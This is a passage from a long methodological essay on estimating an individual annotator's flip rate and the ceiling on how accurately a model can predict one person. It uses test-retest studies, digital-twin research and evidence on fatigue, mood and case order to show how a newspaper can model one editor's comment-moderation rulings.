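In one of Abercrombie and colleagues' tasks, people judged whether texts were offensive, then judged the same texts again two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time, so the disagreement rate r is 0.256. Then 1 − 2r is 0.488, its square root is about 0.70, and the flip rate p is about 0.15. Roughly one answer in seven was not the one the person would usually give. The flip rate is much lower than the disagreement rate because a flip in either answer alone produces a disagreement.

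The study covered four tasks of 50 items each. Thirty people began it, and the results come from the 16 who completed both rounds of every task. Two tasks had three possible labels, which changes the formula slightly because two flips agree only if they produce the same wrong label. If both wrong labels are equally likely, self-agreement is (1 − p)² + p²/2. The last column applies these formulas to the paper's averages.

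| Task | Labels | Agreement between two people | Self-agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 15% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 18% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 16% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 11% |

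Across all four tasks, people agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time. On offensive language, they agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more often than with a stranger. Researchers usually regard the last two tasks as objective, but people were slightly less consistent about whether one sentence follows from another than about what is offensive.

A newspaper needs more than 50 repeats to measure one editor well. If the editor agrees with themselves on 37 of 50 comments (74%), sampling error alone means the flip rate could be between about 7% and 26%. With 200 repeats and the same agreement rate, the range narrows to about 11–20%. Repeating many comments once gives a better estimate of the general flip rate than repeating a few comments many times. But finding the primary label for a particular comment takes several repeats of that comment.

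The pooled formula understates the average flip rate whenever some comments are harder than others. If an editor never wavers on half of the comments and in effect tosses a coin on the other half, two rulings on the same comment will differ a quarter of the time. The formula then gives a flip rate of about 15%. The true average is 25%, and each comment's own rate is either 0% or 50%.

Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping items by how much annotators disagree about them and calculating a flip rate for each group. Wide groups contain more repeats but mix easy items with hard ones. A newspaper with only one editor could instead group comments by its model's confidence score for each. For data without repeats, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's label from the labels of similar people and treat the prediction errors as flips. On a large set of comments rated for toxicity,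 this method gave an average flip rate of 16% or 22%, depending on which data they used to count the errors, compared with 12% from actual repeats. The method works worst for people whose views don't follow those of any group, so it is a poor substitute for retesting one editor.

The "disagreement deconvolution" uses the flip rate mainly to separate people who steadily disagree from people who merely wavered. Suppose four of ten annotators call a comment harassment and the flip rate is 15%. Removing the expected flips gives (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30), or about 36%, as the share whose primary label is harassment. If only one in ten had called it harassment, the result would be negative, and the method would set it to zero. A developer can then score a classifier against everyone's primary labels instead of the majority's.

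On the toxicity data, models had scored up to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the deconvolution, even a classifier that always matched the majority would score only 0.73 once the steady dissenters' labels were counted. Disagreement between people doesn't limit a model of one person, but that person's inconsistent labels for the same item still do.

By the same arithmetic, rare rulings can be mostly flips. If an editor with a flip rate of 15% rejects 20 comments out of 100, only about 7 of the 100 have "unacceptable" as their primary label. About 14 of the 20 rejections would be flips, and a model trained on them would learn to reject comments that the editor normally allows. The numbers would be different if nearly all the flips fell on a few borderline comments, which is another reason to measure easy and hard comments separately.

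### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the two answers are independent and that the primary label stays the same between them. If the editor remembers the first answer, the two aren't independent, and the editor looks more consistent than they are. A bad mood has the same effect if the editor gives both answers on the same afternoon. If the answers are given on different days, a mood on one of them can change the answer, and the formula counts that as a flip. A flip rate from repeats two weeks apart therefore includes flips caused by moods as well as by slips and close calls.

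Changes may also follow a pattern, like the one-step shifts in an expert's labels for the Sumerian myths that Shvets studied. The expert's boundaries between segments agreed across runs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels reached only 0.17 to 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But in one myth, labels began one step earlier or later in another run 30 times, against 12 expected by chance, and in the same place only 8 times, about what chance would produce. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

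An editor who grades insults as mild, moderate or severe might grade everything one step higher in March than in January. The formula would report many flips, even though the editor still ranked the insults in the same order and had moved only the cut-off points. Before treating changed labels as noise, the developer should check whether most of them moved in the same direction.

Peng and colleagues suspect that choices between screen designs also vary for a reason. Someone may notice the layout at one moment and the colours at another, and these may favour different designs. If so, a retest in surroundings that draw attention to different features could give a different flip rate.

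A real change of mind breaks the other assumption. Suppose an editor has a flip rate of 10% and, between the two rounds, makes a considered change on one comment in ten. Their self-agreement falls from 82% to about 76%, and the formula then gives a flip rate of 14% because it treats the considered changes as noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) deliberately had people label the same texts before and after they gained experience of the task, so disagreement between those labels measures learning as well as noise.

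If a person's answers vary independently around a fixed primary label, two answers to the same question can't disagree more than half the time on average, however unsure the person is. So if an editor reverses well over half of their old rulings on some kind of comment, and there are enough repeats to rule out chance, something other than random flips is causing the reversals.

### Is it the person or the comment?

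Comparing the editor with other moderators might show why a ruling wavers. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a matrix that combines agreement between people with each person's agreement with themselves:

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree with themselves** | Subjective: several stable views | Straightforward |
| **People contradict themselves** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or values changing across the population |

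Asking people the same question twice helps separate steady views from random answers. When all the moderators change their answers together, public attitudes may have changed. The paper gives the #MeToo movement as an example of an event that could cause this.

To test the matrix, two researchers with relevant expertise marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to where the items fell in the matrix. But the researchers also disagreed with each other so much, with agreement scores from 0.02 to 0.47 on the four tasks, that their marks were a poor standard to test against. The matrix may be wrong, or people may be unable to recognise ambiguity reliably. Until someone settles this, a newspaper can use the matrix to choose which comments to ask the editor about, but should not use it to decide which rulings are noise.

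### Flips gather around close calls

The kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues show more clearly where flips happen, because participants saw the same pairs of patients many times. Each session contained 60 pairs, and the results come from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, all of whom gave at least 300 answers. To catch inattention, the team included some pairs with a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant, and discarded any session in which a participant got such a pair wrong.

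The stability score was the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice. It estimates 1 − p directly, without the formula. It slightly overstates stability, because someone who chose each of ten answers by tossing a coin would still score 62% on average.

In the larger study, participants departed from their usual choice in at most 1% of answers on the easy pairs and 12–14% on the controversial ones. The smaller study had one pair controversial enough to count, with a rate of 10%. The paper's summary gives a wider range, 10–18%. On the controversial pairs, some people never changed their answer and others split theirs evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had found that 8–20% of people switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

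The 86–88% stability and the 74% self-agreement that Abercrombie and colleagues reported are different measures. If everyone had a flip rate of 12–14%, two answers from the same person would agree only 76–79% of the time. People therefore wavered about as much over who should get a kidney as over whether a contested text was offensive.

The slower answers described in the first section, which point away from carelessness, were most marked on one controversial pair, where participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. Participants in the larger study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. The number of differences between the patients didn't seem to matter much. The patients in one easy pair differed in all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, and people were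 99% stable on it.

The team measured how close each choice was for each participant by estimating how much weight that person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and adding up the weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, choices were more stable when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Some of this correlation may arise because the weights came partly from the same answers, but the pattern is consistent with the longer response times.

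The team then asked whether a person's overall way of deciding varied between sessions. They trained a separate model on each participant's decisions in each session, then used every model to predict decisions for all possible pairs of patients, more than five million in the larger study. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

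Much of the disagreement, though, comes from having so few answers per session. To find out how much, the team simulated a judge who always followed the same list of rules (give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, then to whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on). They trained models in the same way on this judge's answers to the pairs the participants had seen. These models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement between a real person's sessions could arise without any inconsistency.

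Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9 points as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. They may be right, but the invented judge never contradicts itself, and occasional flips by people whose weights stayed fixed would also make the models differ. A better baseline would reverse some of the judge's rulings, mostly on close calls, at the rate people reversed their own when cases were repeated. Only a gap larger than the one this baseline produces would point to changing weights.

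One flip rate for the whole queue is therefore too crude for judging the editor's reversals. For each reversal, the newspaper should use the rate for comments about as close to the editor's threshold as the one reversed.

### How accurate a model can look

Flips also limit how well any model can score, because the developer can check its predictions only against the rulings the editor gave. A model that always predicted the primary label would match a single ruling with probability 1 − p. With a flip rate of 15%, its expected accuracy would be 85%, and all of its measured errors would come from the editor's flips.

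Many evaluations instead use the editor's self-agreement as the ceiling, which is 74.4% in the same example. This is too low because either of the two rulings being compared can be a flip, whereas the ideal model never flips. The ideal model would score 114% of the editor's self-agreement, so a score above 100% doesn't mean that a model knows the editor better than the editor does.

Better test labels raise the ceiling on measured agreement. At the same flip rate, the majority of three independent rulings on a test comment matches the primary label about 94% of the time. Extra rulings help much less on comments where the editor is almost equally likely to rule either way, and the developer is better off marking those as close calls.

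### Digital twins and the two-week retest

Digital twins, or simulated survey respondents, are the best-known models scored this way. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The original version of the paper reported that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey.

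The current version, which uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw accuracy. The last column divides that accuracy by the participants' self-agreement.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
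| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, so a score of 87% is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews and surveys still close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. They didn't help with games played for real money, where no simulation came closer to people's choices than predicting the average.

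Other twins do worse against this kind of baseline. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of about 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions and measured a retest accuracy of 81.72% across 17 tasks. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, recalculated the results and found that the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%.

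Ahn and colleagues then removed the average answer to each question and looked only at how each person differed from it. When people answered again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in these differences was stable and 39% was not. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. The twins captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. Most of what the twins missed was therefore stable rather than noise.

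More data about a person doesn't necessarily help. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which digital twins' accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. Accuracy can miss an improvement, though, because guesses near the average score well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested twins in 19 new studies, therefore also measured, for each question, the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers. It averaged only about 0.20.

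These results contradict Park and colleagues less than they seem to. Ahn and colleagues found that twins captured far more of what was individual about people's views on policies than about anything else, perhaps because the background information was more relevant to those questions. Many of the General Social Survey questions are also about attitudes, and a two-hour interview covers many topics. Ahn and colleagues' twins also ran on older models. The editor's model is worth comparing with a generic moderator as well as with the editor's own consistency, because each student's taste model in the first section predicted the other student nearly as well as its own student.

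Simulated people can also contradict themselves. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared real people who answered the same questions ten days apart with simulated people who answered twice. The real people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, and the standard simulations did so in 15–18%. Nothing had happened to the simulated people between the two rounds, so it would be a mistake to read their shifts as changes of opinion. A developer should run the model of the editor twice on the same comments before blaming the editor for every mismatch.

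### How the ceiling hides real change

Dividing a model's score by a person's self-agreement counts every changed answer as noise, so the 39% that Ahn and colleagues call noise includes any real changes of mind during those four weeks. There may have been few in such a short period, but there could be many over a year, and the adjusted score would then not penalize a model for missing them.

Suppose the model perfectly predicts the old primary labels of the same editor, who has a flip rate of 10% and makes a considered change on one comment in ten. Before the change, the model matches 90% of new rulings. The editor's self-agreement, which is the ceiling, is 82%, so the model scores 110% of the ceiling. After the change, the model matches only 82% of new rulings, but self-agreement between old and new rulings also falls, to about 76%, so the model still scores 108%. The score barely changes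 even though the model is now wrong about every comment on which the editor changed their mind.

If the developer keeps testing the model on the old rulings, it still matches 90% of them, but the ceiling has dropped, so the score rises to 119%. The main results in Park and colleagues' study are calculated this way. They compare the simulations with people's first answers and use the second answers only to measure consistency. Any participant who really changed their mind in those two weeks therefore made the simulations look slightly better. The effect is probably small over two weeks, and the simulations ranked the same when the team scored them against the second answers.

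Predictions based on a person's old answers could become seriously inaccurate over several years. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used answers to a 2014 survey about privacy to predict how Americans would answer later ones. The predictions held up for 2019, but for 2023 their overlap with the real distribution of answers was 0.68, against a baseline of 0.78. The comparison covers the whole population and the surveys asked about different things, so it can't show how much any one person changed. Still, a two-week consistency check in 2014 would not have revealed that the predictions would do poorly for 2023.

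The newspaper can avoid most of this by measuring the ceiling over a short interval, such as two weeks, and using that same figure when it tests the model on later rulings. It should publish the raw accuracy next to the adjusted score, because in the example the raw accuracy fell from 90% to 82% and the adjusted score did not show the drop. It should also score the model separately on comments where the editor's ruling has changed and stayed changed over several sittings. The perfectly outdated model would match only 10% of the new rulings on those comments.

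## Checking for fatigue, mood and order effects

The flip rate counts every departure from the editor's usual ruling as an independent random error, but an angry or tired editor may spend an evening rejecting dozens of comments they would have approved the next morning. To distinguish temporary harshness from a new standard, the developer has to look at how the editor judged everything else in that sitting.

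### Separating the sitting from the view

Suppose the editor scores comments from 0 (harmless) to 10 (vile), and the newspaper removes those that score 5 or more. We can write each score as

y = v + s + bt + e.

Here v is the editor's lasting view of the comment, meaning the score they would give it at the start of an ordinary sitting. The session effect s is the same for every comment in a sitting. The variable t is the number of comments the editor has judged since the last break, and b is how much the scores drift with each one. The residual e covers slips and wavering on close calls.

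Averaging scores from one sitting reduces e but not s. Suppose s has a standard deviation of 0.8 between sittings, e has a standard deviation of 1, and there is no drift. The average of n scores from one sitting has a variance of 0.8² + 1²/n. A hundred scores from one evening therefore give an average with a standard error of about 0.8 points, while one score from each of ten evenings gives about 0.4.

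Each term needs something different from the data:

| Term | What the newspaper needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Lasting view (v) | Scores for the same kind of comment from several sittings |
| Session effect (s) | Comments with known usual scores in every sitting |
| Drift (b) | Timestamps, and a queue in random order |
| Residual (e) | Disguised repeats within a sitting |

Random order matters because drift in the editor's standard is otherwise hard to tell apart from differences between early and late comments. If the software puts reader-flagged comments at the end of the queue, the editor will seem to grow stricter through the shift even if their standard stays the same.

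*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general model of labeling, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the sum of the true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and "situational noise" such as hunger or distraction. The noise term can take a different value for every item, so it doesn't by itself make answers from the same evening correlate. The equation above splits that term into a session effect, a drift and a residual. The paper also lists session-level effects among the remedies for this kind of noise.

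They fitted their model to 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labeled. Errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between annotators (0.30) and least between "trials" (0.22). The two trials were two ways of scoring the same label, so the last figure doesn't measure how much mood, or anything else, changes a person's labels from one sitting to another.

### One harsh evening

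Now suppose jokes about politicians' looks usually score 4.0 and a mixture of other comments usually averages 3.0. From months of shuffled queues, the newspaper knows that this editor's scores rise by 0.02 with each comment. On Tuesday evening, five jokes about looks average 6.2. That is 2.2 points above normal and well over the line for removal, so it looks like a new standard. But the editor also scored 30 other comments that evening:

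| | Jokes about looks | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on Tuesday | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Usual score | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average number of comments judged beforehand | 40 | 25 |
| Rise expected from drift | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rise left to explain | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The session effect estimated from the other comments is 1.2, which leaves only 0.2 of the rise in scores for jokes about looks unexplained. With so few jokes, the standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so there is no evidence here of a new standard. If the other comments had averaged 3.5, drift alone would have explained their rise and the estimated session effect would have been zero. The full 1.4 points would then have been specific to jokes about looks and, at nearly three standard errors, hard to attribute to chance.

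Thirty comments are enough to estimate the session effect fairly well. With only three, the developer should treat about two thirds of their average rise as a session effect, because three comments can easily score high by luck. (The fraction is 0.8² / (0.8² + 1²/n), which is 66% for three comments and 95% for thirty.)

The method assumes that a mood affects judgments of all kinds of comment equally. But if someone mocked an editor's appearance at lunch, the editor may be harsh only on jokes about looks, and the calculation would give the same result as if the editor had adopted a new standard. Only later sittings can distinguish a mood like this from a new standard.

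Many moderation systems record a yes or no instead of a score. The same terms then add up on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). A session effect of 1 on this scale raises the chance of rejection from 50% to 73% for a close call, but only from 2% to 5% for a comment the editor almost always allows. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* similarly treats irrelevant influences on judges as a sign that the judge has only weak preferences about the merits of the case. So a bad mood should mostly change close calls. If the editor also reverses many rulings that used to be easy, an ordinary bad mood is a poor explanation.

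### Parole judges before and after lunch

The best-known evidence that tiredness changes judgments comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days, each divided into three sessions by two meal breaks. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The paper suggests that repeated rulings tire judges until they choose the easier option, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged.

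This reading holds only if weak cases did not tend to come later. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff, who said the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

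Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a subtler problem by simulating a judge who never gets tired. Rulings in the prisoner's favour took longer, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for refusals. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore fill the last few minutes mostly with refusals. With five minutes left, 46% of refusals would still fit, but only 12% of favourable rulings. The simulated judge's approval rate fell about as steeply as the real judges'.

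The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues dispute. When Glöckner removed this assumption, a drop of roughly 15% remained. It came from leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original paper did, combined with a slight tendency for successive rulings to be alike.

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole system with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 rulings and included the cases at the ends of sessions. The approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30%, half the original drop. Each later place in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of approval by 1.4 percentage points, after controlling for the judge, the day and the facts in the file. Eleven of the 12 characteristics they checked were balanced between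 early and late cases. The exception was again whether the prisoner had a lawyer, but the decline remained when they held that constant, and they found little evidence that Glöckner's explanation accounted for it.

Some decline in these courts therefore seems likely, but it is much smaller than the famous figure, and its cause is unknown. Hunger, tiredness and boredom would all produce it, and so would any difference between early and late cases that the files don't record. A newspaper's comment queue can have the same problem. If an editor leaves awkward comments until the end of the shift, the late rulings will look odd because the comments are odd.

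### Does a long shift change professional judgment?

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and effortful choices use up a limited mental resource. Large tests have found little support for the theory. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found an effect of d = 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small.) An earlier meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished null results put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. The original parole result corresponds to a d of 1.96, far more than depletion could plausibly explain. Glöckner allows that real work may tire people more than a laboratory task does, so field studies are a fairer test of whether fatigue affects an editor.

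The best of these is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025). It uses data on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone. The journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data, so they could not search it for a pattern that looked like fatigue.

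The main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for just over half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same pool, in an order that was close to random. Across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were higher by only d = 0.05 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.10). They were also not noticeably more likely to give their usual rating for that kind of complaint (odds ratio 1.07, interval 0.94 to 1.20). A comparison of calls just before and just after a break also showed no effect of fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

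A cruder analysis of the same calls would have led to the opposite conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 a.m. and 21.1% at about midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the rate was probably higher at midnight because different people call at night, when local clinics are closed.

Nobody in the study asked the nurses how tired they felt, and the software that guides them through each call may have kept their judgments steady. The results are also averages, so they could hide an effect if some nurses became more cautious when tired and others less cautious. This matters to a newspaper because it cares about one particular editor.

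Other research does report fatigue effects. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. But analysts may issue the most forecasts on days when companies are hardest to predict, and the nurses' night calls show that such differences can be misleading. It is most sensible to assume that tiredness has little or no effect on an editor working a normal shift, until the editor's own record shows otherwise.

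### Annotators on a long job

Labeling projects are a closer comparison with moderation, though few record when people worked. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two more labels for unclear cases. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

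The researchers suspected that the students had started labeling without paying attention, because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, most clearly for two of the three students. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because run length also depends on the mix of labels. In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labeling such a mixture in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 by chance (1 divided by 1 minus the sum of the squared shares). A student who came to see more tweets as neutral would produce longer runs even while paying full attention. Before calling an editor careless, a newspaper should shuffle the editor's rulings many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

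Labeling speed didn't help identify unreliable labels either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but they sped up most while agreement was still high, and tweets they agreed on took about as long as tweets they didn't. Chew and colleagues recommend monitoring response times for inattention, along with shorter sessions, breaks and random order, but the students' results suggest that a newspaper shouldn't discard a ruling just because it was quick.

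Agreement depended most on how far apart in time the students labeled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The gap itself can't change anyone's label, so something associated with it must explain the difference. The later batches, which had the longest gaps, coincided with tests and the end of the semester. Students who reached the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side. Since nobody labeled the same tweet twice, the falling agreement could mean that the students got tired or that each settled into a slightly different standard. Putting some of an editor's early comments back into the queue near the end of a long job would help distinguish between these explanations.

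### Mood

Psychologists once had striking evidence that a passing emotion could change moral judgments. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised participants to feel disgust whenever they read a certain word, then had them read about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of those who felt disgusted judged that Dan had done something wrong, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something."

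Few of these findings look reliable now. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the experiments, lists studies that used foul smells, dirty rooms, film clips and hand-washing to make people feel disgusted or clean. Many of the early studies had only about 20 people per group. If researchers publish whatever they find, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around those of large ones. Here they were heavily skewed to one side, which suggests that unsuccessful small studies went unpublished. Several direct replications also failed, and the review concludes that the evidence does not support an effect of disgust or cleanliness on moral judgment.

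Meier and colleagues cite studies of other influences on judges, who were harsher after their college football team lost, on hot days, and when short of sleep after the clocks changed. Each study uses past court records to look for the effect of one outside event, and researchers have a great many such events to choose from. Andersson and colleagues make the same complaint about fatigue research, where the freedom to choose what to measure makes it easy to find an effect. These studies are a reason to record an editor's mood, but they are too weak to justify deciding in advance how much to correct for it.

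An effect of hunger is more believable when the choice is about food. The workers described in the second section were probably hungry when they chose next week's snacks, but they might not be hungry when the snacks arrived. Similarly, an angry editor can write a strict new rule at the end of a bad evening, believing it will still seem right next week.

### The comment that came before

There is better evidence that the order of cases affects moral judgments than that disgust does. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* covers experiments in which people judged the same dilemmas in different orders. Judgments of clear cases were stable, but judgments of borderline ones shifted with what people had read before. The results show some publication bias, though the review still treats the effect as real. The effect also seems to go in only one direction, since people were willing to become stricter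 after an earlier case but not more lenient.

If the same is true of the editor, one vicious comment at the start of a shift could make them stricter for the rest of it. That would look just like a bad mood, and the session effect would absorb it. The newspaper can address this by shuffling the queue, but it can't do much about a bad mood.

Most of these experiments gave different orders to different people, so their results are hard to apply to one person. Suppose 60% of one group find a joke acceptable, compared with 50% of another group who read a nastier comment first. This could mean that one person in ten would answer differently in the other order. But the figures would be the same if the nastier comment made 50% of people stricter and 40% more lenient, in which case nine in ten would answer differently.

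In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people more than one version of a question. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is the right design for testing an editor. The newspaper can show the editor the same borderline joke after a brutal comment one week and after a friendly one a few weeks later, then reverse the order for other jokes so that time doesn't favour either version.

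The previous comment may push the next score toward its own score or away from it. A joke may look mild after a threat, which psychologists call a contrast effect. But Meier and colleagues observed in their own data that a judge in the parole hearings was more likely to approve a request just after approving one. They also cite research in which judges fell for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end, which would push the next ruling the other way. A developer can add the previous comment's score to the equation as a term and estimate its sign from this editor's record. The queue again has to be in random order. Otherwise similar comments from the same thread will arrive together, and their similar scores will look like an effect of the previous comment.

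Wording also affects people's answers. In an experiment described in the same review, people answered differently when a choice was said to "result in the death" of one person than when it was said to result in five "being saved", although the outcomes were identical. The differences were large, but they come from a single paper, and in other fields such effects have disappeared when people got a fuller description. A moderation tool should therefore ask its question in the same words every time. If a redesign changes "Should we remove this?" to "Is this acceptable?", the developer should check whether the editor's answers shifted on the day of the change before concluding that the editor has become more tolerant.

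### Estimating the effects for one editor

The averages in these studies are a poor guide to how much any one person is affected. The four annotators whose labels Chew and colleagues analysed reviewed their own labels two months later and marked any whose explanation no longer made sense to them. In the fitted model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, while one a standard deviation above the average rejects about 21% and one a standard deviation below rejects about 2%. Four people are too few for precise estimates, but these figures show how far an individual could be from the average.

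The software can automatically log most of the necessary records, including when the editor made each ruling, how long they had been working, when they last took a break and which comment came before. The editor has to report their own mood and tiredness, and should do so before the sitting starts so that reading abusive comments doesn't affect the answer.

The newspaper should also mix about ten old comments with well-established scores into every sitting, at random positions. If the residual standard deviation is 1, ten such comments are enough to estimate that evening's session effect to within about 0.3 points. They should cover several subjects and include some close calls, because even a strong mood may barely change the scores of easy ones.

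Testing whether this editor gets stricter late in a shift takes more data. Suppose they reject 30% of comments in the first half of their sittings and 35% in the second. Even with 700 rulings in each half, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is only moderate evidence. A busy editor makes that many rulings quickly, but the developer should spread them over many sittings, or a few unusual evenings will dominate the result.

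Discarding everything the editor decided after, say, the third hour is usually a mistake, though it is simpler than correcting the scores. If tiredness doesn't affect this editor, the newspaper loses good rulings for no benefit, and it may also lose most of its examples of what readers write at night. If scores drift upward by 0.02 per comment, the developer can subtract 0.8 from the fortieth score and keep it. The exception is a ruling on a comment the editor clearly didn't read, because subtracting a constant can't recover an opinion they never formed.

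The developer should correct for generous evenings as well as harsh ones, and should always keep the original ruling, since a later analysis may show that the correction was wrong. The equation compares each sitting with the editor's average, so it can't be used to identify the sittings where the editor judged best. If the editor is exhausted four evenings out of five, the one rested evening will look unusually lenient. A newspaper that wants rested judgments therefore has to arrange some sittings when the editor is rested.

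### When the mood has a reason

The correction fails when a mood and a real change of mind begin at the same time. Suppose a local politician resigns on Tuesday afternoon after months of mockery about a facial disfigurement. The editor is upset and also decides the newspaper has been too tolerant of insults in general. That evening, scores for every kind of insult rise by 1.2 points.

The rise could be a session effect, a new standard, or any mixture of the two that adds up to 1.2. All of these would produce the same scores on Tuesday, so even a thousand more rulings that evening would not distinguish them. A developer who automatically subtracts the session effect will erase any new standard on the day it begins. The mood log makes this problem worse here. If the editor reported being angry, and their scores rose by 1.2 points on earlier angry evenings, the correction will look exactly right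 even though the earlier anger had nothing to do with the comments and this anger does.

The developer can check for mood by looking at scores on comments unrelated to the news, such as spam. If the editor is harsher on spam as well, at least some of the rise is probably mood. If spam scores haven't moved, either the editor has a new standard for insults or the anger affects only insults, and the developer can't tell which from Tuesday's rulings. The developer should mark the evening as unresolved, keep the uncorrected scores and ask the editor to note what they had been reading. The developer will need later sittings to settle the question, perhaps several, because the story may stay in the news and keep the editor angry for weeks.

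## Testing whether a change lasts

A new standard outlasts a mood, so the newspaper can learn more about Tuesday evening's rulings by showing the editor similar jokes on later days. The number of later answers it needs depends on how often the editor flips and how likely a change was to begin with.

### Why two answers are not enough

Suppose 2,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, a few weeks apart, and 510 of them give different answers. All 510 may have changed their minds. The same result would be expected if nobody did, but each answer had a 15% chance of being the opposite of the person's view (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%). Many mixtures of real changes and wrong answers would fit equally well.

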